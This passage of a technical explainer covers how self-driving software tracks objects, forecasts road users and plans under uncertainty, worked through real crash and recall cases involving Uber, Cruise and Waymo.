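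A multiple-hypothesis tracker keeps both explanations and their probabilities. A red coat at the left end of the next clear image might be nine times as likely if the two turned back as if they didn't. Seeing it there would change the odds from 60:40 to 60:360. The probability that they turned back would rise from 40% to 86%, and the tracker could adopt the history that goes with that explanation.

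The number of explanations grows very quickly. Ten tracks and ten detections allow 3.6 million one-to-one assignments in a single frame, and the next frame multiplies that number. Trackers therefore use gates to rule out unlikely pairings, keep only the most probable explanations and merge similar ones, so they can discard the true explanation before the evidence for it arrives.

Joint probabilistic data association is a compromise that needs less computation. It updates each track with a weighted average of all the detections that might belong to it. This works well if the detections are close together. But if a cyclist is equally likely to be a metre to the left or right of a lamp post, the average puts the cyclist at the post.

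On a motorway with well-separated cars, a single assignment is nearly always right and is much easier to test. Keeping several possible assignments is more useful in crowds and after an occlusion. Engineers face the same choice with labels. The software can commit to "bicycle", or it can keep a probability for each type of object, with one motion record shared by all the types.

### Starting and dropping tracks

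The software also has to decide when to start tracking a detected object and when to stop. Many trackers do this by counting detections and misses. For example, a tracker might confirm an object after detections in three frames in a row and delete it after five misses in a row. If false alarms at a given spot occur in 5% of frames and are independent, the chance of getting them in three given frames in a row is about 1 in 8,000. Lasting glare would make such runs far more common, as in the obstacle example. At ten frames a second, waiting for the second and third detections takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels 2.7 metres.

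Counting has a worse problem with deletion, because it gives a miss on an open road the same weight as a miss behind a lorry. Trackers can avoid this by storing an existence probability, r, for each track. If p is the chance that the detector would report the object if it were there, a miss changes r to

r(1 − p) / (1 − rp)

Suppose a tracker assigns a probability of 0.95 that an object exists, and the detector reports visible objects 90% of the time. One miss lowers the probability to 0.095/0.145, or about 0.66, and a second lowers it to about 0.16. If the tracker accounts for something blocking the view by setting the chance of detection to only 5%, a miss hardly changes the probability.

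| Misses in a row | Clear view, p = 90% | Blocked view, p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| 10 | below 0.01 | 0.92 |
| 100 | below 0.01 | 0.10 |

The last row again counts the same evidence many times. After 100 frames, or ten seconds, the tracker is close to dropping a pedestrian who is behind a lorry. If the lorry blocks the view completely, p should be zero, and the probability that the pedestrian is there would stay at 0.95.

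The calculation also assumes that objects never leave and that the detector never reports an object that isn't there. Allowing for false alarms in 5% of frames makes little difference in the clear view, where the probability becomes 0.67 after one miss and 0.17 after two. Departures matter more. If a hidden pedestrian has a 5% chance each second of walking off into a shop, the probability that they are there falls from 0.95 to 0.57 after ten seconds, even when p is zero. Their position also becomes less certain, because after four seconds a person walking at 1.5 m/s could be anywhere within 6 metres of where they were last seen.

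To choose p, the probability that the sensor detects a tracked object, the tracker can check whether a nearer object lies between the sensor and the tracked object's predicted position. This check requires good estimates of both objects' positions, and it misses other causes of a low p, such as fog or a dirty lens. The method also works only for objects the car has already detected. A child who has been behind a lorry all along has no track, so the prediction module has to allow for people the car has never seen.

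### The changing labels in Uber's Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. The car was driving itself under a human operator's supervision. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed how the software had labelled her. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

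| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
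| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors kept detecting something, but whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path and relied on a typical goal for the new label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was normally to continue along the lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as static. None of these predictions had her crossing the road.

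Discarding an object's earlier positions makes its speed much harder to estimate. If each measured position has a typical error of 0.2 metres, two positions a tenth of a second apart give a speed with an error of about 2.8 m/s, twice the speed of a person walking. Two positions three seconds apart give an error of about 0.09 m/s, which is small enough to show that someone is walking across the road. Each time the software changed the object's label, it discarded the earlier positions, and its speed error rose back towards the larger figure.

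Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a stop from 44.6 mph takes about 42 metres. The car was about 50 metres from the collision point when the label first changed to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact. Leaving aside delays in the computer and the brakes, the car could have stopped if it had used the history to make a correct prediction at that moment.

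The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then withheld braking for a full second, as Uber had designed it to do. According to the NTSB, Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and the pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. The car travelled almost 19 metres during the pause. By then the software could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and it was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

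Uber's software also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well Volvo's system would have performed. But that system would not have needed the long motion history that Uber's software kept discarding.

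The tracking failure was mainly a failure of memory, and the object model made it worse. The NTSB found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Data association may also have failed 5.2 seconds before impact, when the software treated the lidar's detection as a new object although the radar had already detected the pedestrian. But tracking was only part of the agency's explanation. It said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

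Engineers could have found the weakness before the crash by searching Uber's driving logs for objects whose labels changed several times in a second or two while their positions formed a smooth line. They could also have looked for objects that the software classified as static but detected in a new place each time. At a walking pace of 1.4 m/s, a person would have moved about 1.5 metres while the labels alternated between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, so the company had plenty of recordings to search. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

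### The hidden front of an articulated bus

Keeping old information can also cause a crash if the software relies on it too much. In March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the bus pulled out from a stop ahead of the car, which initially detected both sections. As the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed, but the software calculated that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late.

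Here the tracker correctly treated the hidden section as still present. But it predicted that section's motion incorrectly and gave the prediction too much weight relative to sensor data showing the rear section slowing down.

Suppose the bus was moving at 5 m/s when its front section went out of view, and the bus then braked at 2 m/s². After two seconds it has travelled 6 metres, but a prediction at constant speed puts the front 4 metres too far ahead. A tracker that allows for braking of about this strength would give its prediction a typical error of 4 metres by then. If the sensors measure the rear's position to within 0.2 metres, that measurement also locates the front, because the two sections are joined. A Kalman filter, which weights sources by the inverse of their variance, would give the old prediction only 0.25% of the weight. The prediction could dominate only if the software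 was wrong about the uncertainty or about how the sections constrain each other.

Cruise attributed the collision to an error in predicting the unusual movements of articulated vehicles. In the terms used here, the object model failed, while sensing and memory worked. Cruise's recall report doesn't include enough detail to show whether the software left out the rigid link between the vehicle's sections or gave it too little weight. A later Waymo recall also involved a vehicle that moved unusually, a truck being towed.

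In the logs, the same fault would appear as a growing gap between a vehicle's predicted front and its observed rear. In the example, the gap reaches 4 metres after two seconds, which is impossible for two sections joined by a pivot. An automatic check could flag any pair of linked tracks that separate like this, even on trips where the bus speeds up again and there is no collision. The faulty software had been on the road since 12 January, ten weeks before the crash. Cruise installed an update two days after the crash and filed a recall covering 300 units of its driving system. It reported no other collisions from the same cause.

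### The pedestrian under the Cruise car

In Cruise's second, more complicated case, on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan struck her and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes, and published the analysis with parts blacked out (Cruise, 2024).

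The Cruise car had tracked the woman for about 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan had become consistent with a collision, but its planner checked only whether either path would cross the car's own. Within a second of the Nissan hitting her, the software began to lose track of her. It classified her only intermittently while she was on the Nissan's bonnet and roof, and last classified her 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The car braked and steered 0.25 seconds before impact because it detected occupied space ahead, but it slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before hitting her.

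*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) argues that the car behaved as if it had forgotten a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit a few feet away. The existence calculation supports this criticism. A person in clear view for half a minute cannot disappear from the middle of a road in a second. A change in her shape and position, or something blocking the view, explains a sudden run of missed detections much better. The tracker should therefore have lowered p and widened its estimate of where she might be.

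It is less clear whether better tracking would have prevented the first impact. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided it by requesting braking 0.78 seconds before contact, which was when she landed in the lane. A system that waited for her to land would have had no time to react, while one that responded to the Nissan's collision would have had 2.1 seconds more. Koopman concludes that the car could have stopped. Exponent says the impact may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan, which is hard to reconcile with its own calculation.

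Two errors led the car to drag the woman. After an impact, the software used the latest track to determine which side of the car had been hit. The woman was by then so close to the front bumper that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar, which could detect only a raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane. The track placed her beside the car, so the software classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal impact with a person would have triggered an emergency stop. A side impact triggered a milder response, in which the car pulls over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on the map, so the software rejected the location. The car began to move again about 0.05 seconds after stopping.

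Exponent found that the intermittent labels did not contribute to this decision, because the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian after a collision. Keeping her existence probability at 0.95 would not have been enough, because her estimated position was wrong. Suppose the track placed her 1 metre to the left of her true position. If the software had estimated its typical error at 0.2 metres, her true position would have been five standard deviations away, and it would have calculated that a frontal impact was almost impossible. With an estimated error of 1 metre, her true position would have been only one standard deviation away, which would have been a good reason to keep the car still.

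Sensing was only part of the failure. Cruise's wide-angle left camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the collision until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. Data association and memory had already failed before contact, when the software lost the link between the tracked pedestrian and the unknown object in the road. After contact, it had no working model of a person trapped under the car. The blacked-out passages make it impossible to tell which fault came first in the code.

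Several entries in the car's record contradicted the diagnosis of a side impact. Before the car pulled forward, it had already recorded that the software had just braked for something in front of it. It had also recorded that the left front wheel triggered the anti-lock brakes when it ran over the woman, 0.23 seconds after contact. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed a remote operator's permission before moving. The car stopped after its wheel sensors showed the left rear wheel turning differently from the others, which the software classified as a fault in the car.

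Engineers could search for the earlier part of this pattern in ordinary drives by looking for well-established pedestrian tracks that end within a few metres of the car, with no exit or blocked view to explain why. They could also compare each track near the bumper with the occupied space that other software components report, and flag cases where one is in front of the car and the other is beside it. One month after the crash, Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) listed 950 units for a recall of the collision detection subsystem.

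### An officer's signal behind passing traffic

Waymo's recall over manual traffic control involved a car that moved off after losing sight of a police officer who had signalled it to stop. The car-news site AutoSpies (2026) summarised the recall filing (26E087), which covers 4,488 vehicles. On 8 May 2026, police were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times also reported that the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer.

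Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), filed under a federal order that requires companies to report such crashes, probably covers the same event. It describes a collision in Austin, Texas, in May, though the public copy omits the day. The Waymo car stopped where police were directing traffic and went ahead "after cross traffic cleared". An officer had directed another car into the intersection, and the two collided. Nobody reported an injury, but both cars needed towing. The report mentions neither a stop signal nor a hidden officer. If it is the same crash, someone reading only this report would take it for an ordinary misjudgement of right of way.

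The car had already responded to the officer, so its sensing worked until traffic blocked its view. The failure was most likely in the software's memory. The software may have deleted the officer's track, or it may have kept the track but treated the signal as valid only while the officer was visible. It may instead have retained the signal and treated the clear intersection as permission to go, which would be an error in its model of how officers control traffic. The published accounts don't show which explanation is correct.

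The arithmetic for hidden objects can be adapted to hidden instructions. Suppose the software is 95% sure that the officer has told the car to stop, and officers change their signals every 30 seconds on average, at random times. If traffic hides the officer for two seconds, the chance that the signal hasn't changed is e^(−2/30), or 94%. The instruction then has at least an 89% chance of still applying, so the car should wait. After 20 seconds, that chance could be as low as 49%. If the car kept following the last signal indefinitely, it would block the intersection after the officer had waved it on or left, so it also needs a way to look again or ask for help.

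This fault appears in the logs as an unusually simple sequence: the car recognised a "stop" signal, lost sight of the officer, and set off before recognising a signal to go. A search for that sequence would also find cases where the car set off when the road happened to be empty. According to AutoSpies, Waymo began installing its update in mid-September, about four months after the crash.

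## Predicting other road users and choosing an action under uncertainty

Tracks describe the present, so before the car can choose an action, the prediction module has to forecast where each object could be over the next few seconds. These forecasts quickly become less certain the further ahead they look. If a vehicle's acceleration is 1 m/s² higher than predicted, the forecast position is wrong by 4.5 metres after three seconds and 32 metres after eight.

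### Forecasts as weighted futures

Suppose a car approaches a junction without signalling. It will probably go straight on, but it may turn right. The average of the two paths cuts diagonally across the corner, where nobody drives. Most predictors therefore output several possible paths, called modes, and give each a probability.

One common format is a Gaussian mixture. For each mode, the network outputs a probability, along with a mean position and a covariance for each future moment. The mode probabilities represent uncertainty about what the driver will do. Each covariance gives the size and shape of the remaining uncertainty about the car's position at that moment if the driver does it.

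### Why the best of five guesses is a weak test

The usual accuracy scores give credit for the best of several guesses. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, use one called minADE₅. It is the smallest average distance between the path the vehicle took and any of five paths drawn from the forecast. This is a fair test of whether a predictor considers the right path at all, but it hardly tests the probabilities it assigns to different paths.

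Suppose 70% of cars at the junction go straight on and 30% turn. If a predictor uses these probabilities to draw five paths at random, the true path will be among them about 95% of the time. If it gives each path a probability of 50%, the true path will be among them about 97% of the time, so the predictor scores better with the wrong probabilities. Some benchmarks let the predictor list its paths instead of drawing them at random, and then the probabilities don't affect the score.

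The negative log-likelihood does test the weights. It is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecast gave to what happened, and lower is better. At the junction, its average is 0.61 with the correct weights, 0.69 with equal weights, and 1.39 with a 99% weight on "straight on". For exact positions, engineers replace q with the probability density, so a covariance that is much too small produces a very large penalty.

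### Deep water and the cost of being wrong

The simplest planner treats the most likely forecast as certain. Miscalibrated probabilities therefore affect its plan only if they change which forecast is most likely. This approach often works in steady motorway traffic. But at a junction where 30% of cars turn, the planner would make no allowance for those that do.

A planner can instead choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a dark patch covers the lane ahead, stopping costs 1, entering deep water costs 200, and driving through a shallow puddle costs nothing. These costs are invented. If p is the probability that the water is deep, driving on has an expected cost of 200p, so the car should stop whenever

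200p > 1, or p > 0.5%

A planner that acted on the likeliest forecast would keep driving until p reached 50%.

With the lower threshold, the software's probabilities must be well calibrated even when they are very small. If it assigns a 0.3% probability of deep water to a class of patches and 2% of them are deep, the car will drive on at an expected loss of 4, when stopping would have meant a loss of 1. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need about 600 independent examples without any deep water to show that the true rate is below 0.5%.

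Waymo's flood recall, 26E026, involved a decision of this kind. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected that a flooded road with a 40 mph limit might be impassable but only slowed down, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA. With the invented costs, the car should have stopped unless the chance of deep water was below 0.5%. That threshold would rise only to 1% even if entering slowly halved the damage.

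Waymo left the "cause" field blank, so outsiders can't tell whether the software underestimated the danger, overestimated the harm of stopping, or never compared the two. The defect affected only faster roads, where traffic behind may hit a stopped car. If the harm of stopping there were rated 10, the threshold would be 5%, which could explain why the software behaved differently on such roads, but this is a guess. Four days after the event, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The interim limits on weather and routes keep the cars from facing the decision but don't correct how the software makes it. In May, Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

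### Limiting the probability of a collision

Engineers who don't want to assign a numerical penalty to a crash can limit its probability instead, an approach called chance-constrained planning. Shah and colleagues' planner draws an ellipse around each predicted position of another vehicle, large enough to contain that vehicle's centre with a chosen probability. It then enlarges the ellipse to allow for the size of both vehicles and keeps the car outside it.

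If the uncertainty is the same in every direction, with standard deviation σ, the ellipse is a circle of radius

σ√(−2 ln(1 − c))

where c is the chosen probability. With σ = 0.5 metres and c = 99%, the radius is 1.5 metres. If the true σ is 1 metre, that circle contains the other vehicle's centre only 68% of the time, and the upper bound on the collision probability is really 32% when the software reports 1%. An overestimate also causes trouble. With σ = 1.5 metres, the radius is 4.6 metres, more than the width of a lane, and the car may find no way past.

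The limit applies to each predicted moment separately, so over a plan with ten moments, a 1% limit allows a total collision probability of up to 10% for each nearby vehicle.

The planner also enforces the limit in every mode, however improbable, so it leaves as much room for a 1% turn as for a 70% one. The mode weights affect only the part of the calculation that covers comfort and staying close to the route. Wrong weights therefore do limited harm in this design, but if the predictor omits a mode, the planner leaves no room for it. The car's next control command has to suit all the modes, while later commands can depend on which one occurs.

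### The nuPlan study

Shah and colleagues tested whether a planner performs better when the predictor receives the detector's uncertainty about each object's class. They compared two predictors with the same underlying design. Trajectron++ receives each object's position and motion, while HAICU also receives class probabilities, such as 60% cyclist and 40% pedestrian. They trained both on a dataset that includes these probabilities, then connected each to the chance-constrained planner.

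The planner was tested on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded drives, in closed loop, meaning that the simulated car follows its own plan and the surrounding traffic reacts to it, so a bad decision affects later steps. A third predictor projected everything forward at its current speed and direction, with a small fixed uncertainty. The table gives the results for eight-second forecasts.

| Measure | Trajectron++ | HAICU | Constant velocity |
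|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-five error, metres (lower is better) | 4.71 | 5.70 | 3.87 |
| Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 3.29 | 1.95 | 1,720 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Time to collision, seconds (higher is better) | 1.19 | 2.52 | 1.69 |
| Overall driving score (higher is better) | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

HAICU had the worst best-of-five error but the best driving score, which supports the case against judging predictors by their best guess. Shah and colleagues conclude that the quality of the whole distribution predicts driving performance better than the accuracy of individual paths. The constant-velocity predictor doesn't fit this conclusion well. Its log-likelihood was hundreds of times worse than Trajectron++'s, yet its driving score was much better, and close enough to HAICU's that chance could explain the gap. Shah and colleagues also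 credit HAICU with better calibration, but its calibration error was the same as Trajectron++'s at eight seconds and slightly worse at three. HAICU's advantage may come from narrower forecasts.

A more serious limitation is that nuPlan contains no class probabilities, so HAICU drove without the input that the study was about. On the training dataset's recordings, which do include them, HAICU's three-second forecasts had a best-of-five error of 0.63 metres, compared with 0.72 for Trajectron++, and a better log-likelihood. But the team did not run the planner on those recordings. The results therefore suggest that class uncertainty improves forecasts, but do not show that it improves driving.

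The team also multiplied the predicted covariances by factors from one quarter to five before passing them to the planner. With HAICU, the driving score was 0.77 at one third of the original covariance, 0.73 at the original and 0.64 at five times the original. Cutting the covariance to a quarter increased the distance the car covered from 60% to 70% of a human expert's, but reduced the time to collision from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds. HAICU's forecasts were probably too wide. With Trajectron++, no factor raised the score above 0.58. Most of these differences are no larger than the statistical error, so the best factor is uncertain.

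### When more information would change the plan

A car can also slow down to get a better look. Belief planning, formally called planning in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), takes this into account. The planner keeps a probability for each possible state of the world and models how later observations would change those probabilities and the car's next actions.

In the flood example, suppose slowing down costs 0.1 and shows whether the water is deep while the car can still stop. Stopping if the water is deep costs another 1, so the expected cost is 0.1 + p. This is better than driving straight on when p is above about 0.05%, and better than stopping at once when p is below 90%. Slowing down was therefore a sensible first response to the flood in April, provided the car could still stop and would do so unless the closer view ruled out deep water. If the closer view gives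 no new information about the depth, the 0.5% threshold still applies.

Belief planning needs more from perception than the other methods do, because it requires both calibrated probabilities now and a model of what the sensors will detect later in each possible scene. If that model overstates how well a camera can judge the depth of water, the car will drive up to the flood to get information that the camera cannot provide. The computation also grows quickly. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, ten steps produce about a million branches, so practical planners examine only a sample.

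The same losses determine which uncertainties are worth resolving. The value of knowing an answer for certain is the expected loss from the best action chosen without it, minus the expected loss when the car chooses the best action after learning it.

| Probability of deep water | Best action without more information | Value of a certain answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Drive on | 0.02 |
| 0.5% | Either | 1.00 |
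| 50% | Stop | 0.50 |
| 95% | Stop | 0.05 |

The answer to a request for help is most useful when the probability is at the decision threshold of 0.5%, although the software is much less certain about the water when the probability is 50%. A system that asked for help whenever it was least certain would often ask when the answer made little difference.

*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a simulated car that can query a large vision-language model over a network. The car's software generates several plausible versions of the scene, plans a route through each, and estimates how much identifying the correct version would improve the plan. It queries the model only if the expected gain is large enough and the answer should arrive before the car reaches the obstacle.

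In the CARLA simulator, the team placed seven vehicles and four unfamiliar objects, such as a bin and traffic cones, along a route of about 110 metres. Over ten runs, the car averaged 25.9 seconds without help, 24.1 seconds with a query every five seconds, and 22.4 seconds when it chose its queries by expected gain. In the illustrated run, the car sent two queries with the selective method and four with fixed intervals. In a second set of tests, with 30 runs for each setting, selective querying was slightly slower than fixed intervals with zero or one unfamiliar object and about 5% faster with two.

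The method can only account for uncertainty that the detector reports. The car's detector flagged as unfamiliar 61% of objects from classes it had not been trained on. If it confidently mislabels one of the remaining 39%, every simulated version of the scene may contain the same mistake, and the estimated gain from asking will be small.

### Worst-case rules

Some engineers prefer rules that don't depend on forecast probabilities. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS assumes that other road users may do the worst thing within stated limits, and requires the car to keep enough distance to cope. For a car following another, the minimum gap is

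vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here v is the rear car's speed and u is the front car's speed. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B.

If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 29 metres. The rule doesn't use the probability that the front car will brake, so a badly calibrated forecast cannot shrink the gap.

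But the rule relies on measured positions and speeds. If the front car is actually travelling at 17 m/s, the gap should be 36 metres, and a car that keeps 29 metres is breaking the rule without detecting it. RSS also can't protect against an object that the detector has missed. Safety therefore still depends on the rate of serious perception errors, which is why the same paper needs to assume that different sensors fail almost independently. The braking limits are also a compromise. If engineers assume very hard braking, the car leaves long gaps that other drivers cut into, but if they assume gentle braking, the guarantee fails when someone brakes harder.

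### End-to-end networks

An end-to-end system trains perception, prediction and planning together, so the network learns to turn camera images into a path. Modules don't have to pass calibrated scores to each other, and the network can learn to use weak cues that separate modules would discard. However, engineers may have no explicit probability to check against a threshold. If the network is overconfident on unfamiliar roads, this directly affects the path.

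*SUPER-AD* (Ryu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds an explicit probability to such a network. It uses only cameras and estimates the probability that the car can drive on each small patch of ground. It pulls ambiguous estimates towards 0.5, so 0.90 becomes a score of 0.71, while 0.99 becomes 0.95. It then judges each candidate path by its worst patch.

Ryu and colleagues tested several versions on the hardest scenes of NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded drives. The basic camera system scored 59.7 out of 100. Adding the map of drivable ground raised this to 66.6, and adding the map's uncertainty raised it to 69.2, so most of the gain came from the map itself. A human driver's recorded paths scored 89.7. A version that used outlines of the road edges with uncertainty attached, instead of the patch-by-patch map, scored 59.0, no better than the basic system. The researchers argue that uncertainty estimates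 of this kind fail where they are most needed, because they depend on the system having drawn the outline roughly right.

These tests cover uncertainty about where the road is, but not about what other people will do. Other road users in the benchmark also follow their recorded paths without reacting to the car, so the scores give little evidence about how well the car would negotiate with them at a junction.

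### One pickup, two collisions

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The truck was driving in the center turn lane, and the pickup jutted into the lane to its right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speeds, and nobody was injured, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

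Waymo said that its software may have incorrectly predicted the motion of vehicles towed in this position. It did not publish the faulty forecast, but a calculation shows how one could arise. Cars normally move in the direction they point. If a vehicle points 20° away from its direction of travel and moves at 10 m/s, a predictor that relies on its heading will shift it sideways by 3.4 metres every second, so it would seem to clear the lane within one second.

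The fault resembles Cruise's error with the articulated bus, since both predictors modeled two linked vehicles poorly. Giving more weight to the observed motion would help, because a second of tracking would show that the pickup was not leaving the lane. The predictor could also keep a second mode, in which the pickup keeps moving as it has so far. A chance-constrained planner would then leave room for the pickup, even if that mode had a low probability.

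Waymo described an encounter with such a vehicle as "exceptionally rare", and its recall covered only 444 cars. But the chance of meeting an odd vehicle differs from the chance of hitting it after meeting it. Both cars ran the same software, so the two collisions were not independent. Nobody has published how many other Waymo cars passed the pickup safely, so the chance of a collision after such an encounter is unknown. Waymo finished updating its fleet on 12 January 2024.

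### Moving off beside school buses

In the school-bus case, a change to the prediction software affected a separate, long-standing feature that stopped Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then sometimes calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

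A threshold chosen for one predictor can fail when that predictor is replaced. Suppose the car moves when the predicted probability that it is blocking the bus exceeds 50%. If the old predictor gave 20% for a bus that was loading children and the new one gives 60%, the car will now move, even if the new predictor is more accurate on average. The right choice also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If the harm of holding up a bus is rated 1 and the harm of passing one while children are crossing is rated 200, even a 60% chance of blocking the bus would not justify driving on.

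Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September 2025 and knows of 12 citations but no collisions linked to the fault. It updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, for 3,067 vehicles, in December. With the new software, a car no longer prioritises keeping out of the way over staying still for a bus with active signals. The car's behaviour therefore depends less on the intention forecast, but the car still has to recognise that the signals are active. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and refused Texas authorities' requests to suspend service in school districts.

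Violations continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. It sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the worker replied "No". The car then passed the bus, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and nobody was hit.

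Asking was reasonable because the right action depended on whether the bus's signals were active. The NTSB's preliminary report doesn't explain how the software weighed the answer, but Bayes' rule shows why one answer may not be enough. Suppose the car is 90% sure that the signals are active, and remote workers give the wrong answer 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is still about 16%. If passing a bus with active signals is 200 times as bad as waiting, the car should stay where it is and ask again.

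NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said the remedy was complete. NHTSA will also examine what caused these later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

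Neither statement gives a failure rate. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, much less time than has passed since. If there had been ten incidents a month for two months and then three a month for eight school months, most would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen by 70%. Citation counts are also incomplete, because schools close in summer and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and pursues it. To compare failure rates, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses Waymo cars met in each period and how many they passed. The January case suggests that at least some of the later incidents had a different cause from the one in the recall.

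### How fast to pass a place that could hide a child

The hardest people to predict are those the sensors have not detected. For example, an SUV hid a nine-year-old girl before a Waymo car struck her near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes the SUV as double-parked, but the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video, describes five vehicles queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one through its right rear door, on the side away from the approaching Waymo car, and crossed between that vehicle and the large SUV in front of it. She reported minor injuries.

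Waymo says its car braked from 17 mph to less than 6 after the child appeared. NHTSA is also investigating whether the car was cautious enough beforehand, given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A planner that considers only tracked objects treats the probability of a hidden child as zero. A belief planner can estimate the probability that a child is hidden in each gap between vehicles, and raise it near a school at 8:30 a.m. RSS would assume that someone may run out at up to a stated speed.

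If someone first appears at distance d, a car travelling at speed v can stop in time only if

vr + v² / (2k) ≤ d

where r is the delay before braking and k is the deceleration. Suppose r is 0.2 seconds and k is 7 m/s². Slowing from 17 to 6 mph then takes 5.1 metres, including the delay. The table shows what would happen at other speeds if a child appeared at that distance.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Speed at contact |
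|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2.3 m | Stops in time |
| 15 mph | 4.6 m | Stops in time |
| 17 mph | 5.6 m | 6 mph |
| 20 mph | 7.5 m | 13 mph |
| 25 mph | 11.2 m | 21 mph |

Small differences in speed matter a great deal at such short range. The Waymo car was well below the site's 25 mph speed limit, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet before the point of impact. In this calculation, a car at 15 mph stops half a metre short. The calculation is an illustration, not a reconstruction of the crash, because it depends on Waymo's figure for the final speed and on an assumed delay and braking rate. A slower car would also have reached the spot later, when the girl was somewhere else.

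Driving at 15 instead of 17 mph past 50 metres of queuing cars adds about 0.9 seconds to the trip. If engineers treated hitting a child as being as bad as a million seconds of delay, and if the lower speed would prevent the collision, slowing down would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a child running out was above about one in a million. Nobody can calibrate such a small probability for a particular street, so a fixed speed rule near schools may be more reliable than a forecast.

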